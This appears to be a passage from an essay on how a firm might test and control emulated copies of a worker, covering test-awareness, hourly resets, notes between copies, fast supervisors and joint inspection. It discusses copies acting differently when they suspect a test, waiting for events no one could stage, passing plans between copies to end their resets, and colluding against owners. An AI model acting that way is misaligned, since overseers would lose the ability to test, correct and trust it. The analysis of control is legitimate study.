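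Klehe and Latham found something similar outside the laboratory. They studied 167 Canadian business students, whose teammates rated their teamwork under ordinary conditions and over a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both sets of ratings, but motivation, measured by asking students about past choices and future intentions, predicted only the ratings for ordinary conditions.

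Across studies, typical and maximum performance correlate at about .42. By the rule in Funder's textbook, someone who is better than average at their best has about a 71 percent chance of being better than average day to day. Sackett warns that few studies compare the two fairly, because field studies often measure them on different tasks or at different times, and laboratory sessions are too short to show how people work over the long term.

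This is worse for the firm than a loss of accuracy, because diligence is largely how hard people try when they don't have to, and everyone tries on a test they recognise. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* makes a similar point about extraversion. A moderately talkative person with a good enough reason may act more extraverted than someone who is usually more outgoing. A clerk who resents orders could likewise act more docile than Ruth for an afternoon.

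Questionnaires have a similar problem. Some psychologists think a test of maximum performance should ask "What should you do?" and a test of typical performance should ask "What would you do?", though *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* disputes this. Job applicants have a strong incentive to say what they should do even when asked what they would do.

Faking is a much more serious problem when the firm chooses an extreme scorer. Suppose a questionnaire score is the sum of a person's conscientiousness and how much they exaggerate it, and that the two are unrelated and vary equally. The highest scorer out of a million would then be, on average, 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in both. The firm would have found someone who is very careful but also very willing to tell employers what they want to hear. That willingness may be harmless in a clerk who matches invoices, but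 not in one who has to report mistakes.

One remedy is to test people without their knowledge, as Hartshorne and May did when they secretly recorded children's exam answers. Emulation makes this easier, because a new copy from the saved state has no memory of the last test. But Ruth would presumably know that she had been scanned and that firms test their copies, so even a copy in its first test might suspect that it was being tested.

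### Copies that suspect a test

Hanson sees an advantage in such suspicion. He expects emulations to agree to be placed occasionally in simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. A copy in an unusual situation will then suspect a simulation, and he thinks this will make it especially loyal and reliable. If he is right, copies would behave best in unusual situations, which the firm knows least about.

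A simple model shows when this works. Let *q* be the probability, in the copy's opinion, that the situation is a test. If the copy betrays the firm, it gains *G* when the situation is real and loses *L* when it is a test. A copy that cares only about these payoffs stays loyal if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If the gain is nine times as large as the loss, *q* has to be above 90 percent, so the firm must stage more than nine such situations for every real one. The firm should be able to afford this, since copies are cheap and truly strange situations are rare. If the firm staged a thousand for each real one, a copy would stay loyal unless it stood to gain at least a thousand times as much as it could lose.

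This conflicts with Shulman's resets. A copy that the firm will delete at the end of the hour has almost nothing to lose by failing a test, so *L* is close to zero and even a small temptation could sway it. The firm could threaten to retire the whole line of Ruth's copies, which would deter a copy that cared about the others. Shulman's self-sacrificing emulations would care, but a group so loyal to its own members might also act together against its owner.

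The copy's suspicion also depends on how good the simulations are. If the same few people write all the staged emergencies, a copy might learn to recognise their style, or wait for an event that nobody could have staged. And if the firm really had lost control of its computers, it could no longer punish a copy that guessed correctly.

Suspecting that a situation is staged can also make someone more willing to follow harmful orders. Many of Milgram's participants doubted that the shocks were real, which probably made it easier for some to continue. A copy that takes every emergency for a drill might follow an order to shut down a hospital's power supply because it assumes the hospital isn't real.

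Still, the firm may not need to know what Ruth would do if she were certain that nobody was testing her, as long as its copies are never certain of that. A copy that lives for an hour, suspects that someone is watching and accepts an instruction to do its best meets all three of Sackett's conditions for its entire life. Its everyday performance would be its maximum performance, and a test under the same conditions would be a fair sample of its work. This argument is more convincing for effort than for loyalty, because a copy loses little by working hard for an hour but might lose a great deal by passing up its only chance of escape.

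### Situations nobody thought to stage

Even exhaustive testing can include only situations that a person has imagined or a program has generated. Within those limits, emulation largely removes the shortage of data that makes diary studies a poor guide to rare lapses. A million copies running at a thousand times human speed live through a billion hours in one calendar hour. To rule out lapses more frequent than one in a billion hours, the firm would need about three billion hours without a lapse, which the copies would complete in about three calendar hours.

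The calculation holds only if the test hours are independent and have the same mixture of situations as the working hours. A thousand runs of the same saved state with the same inputs count as one trial. If the test hours never include a convincing message from a thief who has stolen the manager's password, three billion hours without a failure are no evidence about how Ruth would respond to such a message.

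The best reply is that the firm can limit what its copies encounter, so it has less to predict. A copy that spends its hour matching invoices to orders meets far fewer kinds of situation than a clerk does in fifteen years, and ordinary software could reject any message that doesn't fit a tested pattern. For this job, the firm needs only what Doris calls a local trait. It could also start with a few hundred copies on real work and use every surprise as a new test of the same saved state. But copies confined like this can do only routine work, and much of the value of a human mind lies in dealing with the unexpected.

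### What an hourly reset prevents

Resetting works well against slow change. In the decay model from the panel studies, trait scores correlate .98 from one year to the next. The gap between a copy and its template would then have a standard deviation of about 0.2 after a year and about 0.002 after an hour.

Resetting also restores the copy's mood. An ordinary clerk has good and bad hours, but the firm could start every copy from an hour when Ruth was rested and attentive, which should prevent many lapses. Every copy would also start with whatever was wrong with her at that time, and copies that share a fault can all fail together.

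Resetting the copies can't remove a reaction that Ruth had from the start, because every fresh copy will have it too. An hour can also be long enough for a person's behavior to change. The businessman in Milgram's laboratory went from confident to stuttering in 20 minutes.

In a thought experiment from 2011, somebody scans a scientist who is as ethical as Gandhi and as clever as Einstein, runs the emulation at very high speed, and gives it the mission of taking over the world for everyone's good. The emulation returns to its original state after every hour of its experience. It can leave its successor written notes in a virtual library, but nothing else carries over.

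One participant in the discussion asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough to prevent a change of values. Another answered that no one could be certain, but that an hour gives far less opportunity for change than a thousand years. That is right for a single copy, but each copy can influence later ones through the notes. A copy that came to dislike the resets could leave a plan for ending them, along with its reasons. The reset would erase that copy's change of values, but the next copy would read the reasons and might find them just as persuasive. Even if this were very unlikely in any one hour, it could still happen over the many hours the emulation would live through.

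The firm could respond by controlling what information passes between copies. Hanson describes a "safe" where copies can examine private information but send out only a single yes or no. A copy of Ruth could audit secret accounts there and report only whether they balance. This would make it hard for the copy to plot with others, but also to explain what is wrong with the accounts.

### Learning and long jobs

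Resetting a copy after an hour also erases what it learned in that hour. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and he expects them to do most of the work despite the lost learning.

Notes are a poor substitute for memory because they take time to read. If each copy runs for an hour and adds a page that takes a minute to read, and nobody removes any pages, the sixty-first copy will spend its whole hour reading. Shulman proposes letting one copy learn what the job requires, then saving its new state and making the short-lived copies from that.

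The new state also contains everything else that happened to the copy while it was learning. If the firm saves Ruth at the end of each hour and starts the next hour from that save, after 2,000 hours it has a clerk who has gone through an ordinary working year and a year's worth of change. The firm would do better to start many short-lived copies from one trained state, and to repeat its tests whenever it trains a new state. It could put the trained copy and the original through the same staged situations and look for differences.

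The firm should not rely on the trained copy to report how it has changed. In *A world of competing human emulations*, one person suspects that a faster copy of himself would soon have different values, and another replies that people usually endorse the way their values change. If so, a copy that had become less obedient might honestly regard this as an improvement. The firm could ask a fresh copy of Ruth for a second opinion.

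Some jobs cannot be split into hours. A supervisor has to remember what each subordinate promised last month, and a negotiator has to know the other side. Many of these jobs also involve power over others, so the firm would have to give up resetting where it has most reason to fear a change in behaviour. It could reduce the danger by separating memory from authority. A long-lived copy could track the negotiations and recommend a payment, while a fresh copy with no stake in the outcome decided whether to approve the payment.

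Hanson has a broader objection in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that adapt to different tasks develop different skills and may be hard to merge into one mind. A firm that made all its short-lived copies from a single central version would therefore innovate less, and the version that was best on average might be worse at each task than a specialist. He also argues that evolution and culture have already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

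The firm could respond by keeping a separate template for each kind of work. Hanson partly accepts this, since he expects all the workers on some range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation. But each template would need its own tests, so more templates would mean more chances to miss a problem. His point about agility is harder to answer, because a firm that tests a thousand people and keeps the most loyal may be keeping the least observant.

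### Supervisors who are too slow

At a thousand times human speed, a copy lives an hour in 3.6 seconds, which is too short for a human supervisor to read its report before the firm deletes the copy. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey adds that the best copies would go into management and run even faster, so they might do thousands of years' work between human inspections. He expects that a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one that gave its managers more freedom.

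The firm could use supervisors that run as fast as the workers. A timer can delete a copy without human help, software can check the sums, and copies of somebody other than Ruth can read the reports. But the firm would then have to trust these inspectors, who have power over the workers and whom no human can watch either. Giving the inspectors short lives too would help, if their work fits into an hour.

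A simpler answer is to run the copies more slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand copies at human speed would cost about as much as one copy at a thousand times human speed. For work that divides easily, such as checking a million invoices, the firm would get the same output for the same money. Human inspectors would still be far outnumbered, but they could sample the work and stop a bad batch before it had gone on for years. Slowing down doesn't help when each step depends on the one before, as in designing a complicated product, because a rival with faster copies would finish first.

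### Pressure to skip the precautions

Shulman worries that operators could alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Some alterations might raise output but also the risk of insanity or changed values, and he argues that firms in a fiercely competitive market might have to adopt them or go out of business. The firm that tested Ruth carefully could then lose to one that used an untested variant of someone else.

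Testing may cause little delay, because the copies' speed also shortens the tests. A full year of trials at a thousand times human speed takes about nine hours. Shulman suggests that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a delay of several months would be ruinous. The larger losses would come from using computers for tests instead of paid work, confining copies so tightly that they can't do some tasks, and rejecting profitable variants that the firm can't show are safe.

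A firm also has little reason to consider the harm its copies might do to others. Suppose a variant raises output by a fifth and has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year. Each firm could reasonably expect to avoid one, but if a thousand firms used the variant, there would be one disaster a year on average. Making firms pay for the damage would discourage them from using the variant only if the damage were small enough for them to pay.

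Shulman's best answer is joint enforcement, in which rival states could send mixed teams of inspectors to watch for dangerous experiments. Each state would supply copies of an emulation it had tested itself. Regularly resetting the inspectors to their saved versions would stop them from carrying home secrets they could use in an attack. This relies on the same testing and resetting that the inspectors would be there to protect, but no state would have to trust another's tests, because every team would include its own copies. The states would need to agree while careful and careless operators were still fairly evenly matched, because careless operators that had grown much larger would have little reason to let the inspectors in.
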